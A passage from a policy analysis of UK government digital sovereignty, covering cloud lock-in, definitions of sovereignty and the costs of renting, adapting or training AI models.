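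The cloud layer may be harder to leave. The committee puts government spending on cloud services at about £10 billion a year. In March 2026 HMRC, which had spent years getting out of its giant contract with Capgemini, gave AWS a ten-year contract worth £472 million. AWS was the only bidder, even though HMRC now employs far more technologists than it did under Capgemini. The tender notice had been "for hyperscalers only", meaning the very largest cloud companies, according to Computer Weekly's *Flaws in government procurement show in HMRC £473m AWS award*. Critics wanted shorter contracts that give as much attention to leaving a supplier as to signing with one.

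#### Two meanings of sovereignty

The argument depends partly on what sovereignty means. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2026), one MP suggested that sovereign technology is whatever a foreign power could not switch off, and cited the International Criminal Court's Microsoft systems. (The court's prosecutor reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never cut off the court.) Onwurah quoted a looser definition from the House of Commons Library, based on whether an organisation can make informed choices about its technology.

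Hiring technologists helps with sovereignty in the Library's sense but does little for it in the MP's sense, which depends on who owns the supplier and which laws bind it. Replacing Palantir with a British company would help in the MP's sense by putting the platform beyond an American president's reach, but a hospital could be just as stuck with a British supplier.

In July the committee warned that Britain could lose access to important AI systems "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026), which connected the warning to recent American restrictions. The federal order against Anthropic applied only to American agencies, but it showed how quickly a government could turn against a leading model.

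The government answered the June report in October. According to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), it agreed to write a strategy against lock-in, based on stronger internal capacity and open standards. It neither promised to use the Palantir break clause nor ruled it out. It also said its financial systems couldn't produce yearly figures for what departments spend on digital transformation, so any progress will be hard to measure. In June, Bill McCluggage, the government's deputy chief information officer until 2012, told Computer Weekly that he would be surprised if more than a handful of the recommendations became policy soon.

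The plan also assumes expertise that departments may lack. Laura Gilbert, a former head of the Incubator for AI, told the committee that digital expertise in government was "far below industry" and that the people in charge of technical work had often been directors general in other areas. Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026), an online summary of the report, quotes her evidence.

### Rent, adapt or build

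A government that wants more control of the model layer has several choices. Lu and colleagues arrange them from the least control to the most:

- Pay a company for each request. This is the quickest to start and needs almost no hardware, but the data leaves the government's network.
- Rent a private copy of a company's model, which can sit inside an approved cloud and stay the same until the agency agrees to a new version.
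- Keep the company's model but connect it to the agency's own documents, or license the model and train it further on them.
- Download an open-weight model and adapt it.
- Train a model from nothing.

They count the last two as building. Their figures for computing show how different those two are. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour, and the two complete sets of figures both imply a price of $2, which the other estimates below borrow. The chips weren't identical, so these are rough:

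| Model | How it was made | GPU-hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | From nothing | about 6 million | about $12m (estimate) |
| DeepSeek V3 (China) | From nothing | 2.8 million | $5.6m |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (United States) | From nothing | 1.4 million | $2.75m |
| SEA-LION 70B (Singapore) | Adapted from Meta's Llama | 76,160 | about $150,000 (estimate) |
| SEA-LION 9B (Singapore) | Adapted from Google's Gemma | 1,350 | about $2,700 (estimate) |

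Switzerland's and Singapore's 70B models each have about 70 billion weights, but adapting an existing model to make Singapore's took about an eightieth of the computing used to train Switzerland's. A ministry could pay for such an adaptation out of an ordinary project budget.

These sums badly understate the total cost because they usually cover only the final training run, not failed experiments, staff or data collection. Training on thousands of chips is also unreliable. Meta's 54-day run for its largest Llama 3 model stopped unexpectedly 419 times, nearly eight times a day. Companies replace their models within months to about a year, so a government that trains its own has to keep paying or its staff will go back to ChatGPT. Lu and colleagues know these problems first-hand, as some of them worked on SEA-LION and Apertus. That experience may also make them favour building, though they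 recommend no single route and expect most countries to mix them.

Running an open-weight model costs money too. A department that rents a server with eight chips at $2 an hour each, day and night, would pay about $11,700 a month. If a company charges $3 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the server is cheaper only above 3.9 billion tokens a month. At 2,000 tokens a request, that is nearly two million requests a month, or about 97,000 every working day. Large tax and benefits departments might reach that number, but most councils wouldn't come close, and the estimate excludes the cost of engineers to keep the server running. For most public bodies, then, the reason to host a model is control or confidentiality, and they should expect to pay extra for it.

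A model built within a country doesn't necessarily give a particular ministry any more control. Lu and colleagues' definition of a government-built model includes those made by universities, state-owned companies and private firms under enough government influence. Swiss universities and a national computing centre made Apertus. A Swiss ministry that uses it has a friendlier supplier that publishes its work, but the ministry still relies on people it doesn't employ.

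### How much can staff change?

The speed at which models change is a strong argument for in-house capacity. If companies replace a model once or twice a year, an agency with ten AI tools faces ten to twenty replacements a year, and each could make a tool worse. Under the old outsourcing contracts, an agency could go years without needing to judge its supplier's technology again. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies review model updates and their dependence on suppliers every three or six months. The framework is untested, but its schedule fits the pace of releases. An agency without technical staff would have to rely on the supplier's claims at each review, and most of the AI vendors who filled in fact sheets for American cities gave no performance results.

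Sceptics reply that these skills don't give a government control over the model itself, which matters most. An excellent team can move from Anthropic to OpenAI in a week, but both are American companies that can raise prices or change what their models will and won't do. A few companies also set the pace of improvement, so the team will spend part of every year adjusting to decisions it had no say in. Better engineers make this easier to manage, but they may even deepen the dependence, because a department with capable staff will build more tools on rented models than one without.

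Each argument is right about a different risk. The common risk is losing one supplier through a price rise, a withdrawn model or a political quarrel, and in-house staff largely determine whether switching takes a few days or causes a long outage. Losing every American supplier at once is much less likely, but a gateway and a test set don't help if there is nothing left to switch to.

To guard against that risk, an agency needs a model it already holds. It can download an open-weight model, test it on its own questions and keep it ready on government computers, where no company or president can delete it. The model would still run on imported chips, and it would fall behind the rented models unless the agency replaced it regularly. Whether it is good enough depends on the job. If Minute stopped working, officials would take their own notes for a while, but if a department lost the model it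 used to read incoming benefit claims, the failure could leave people without money. That department needs a spare model and engineers on its staff to run it.
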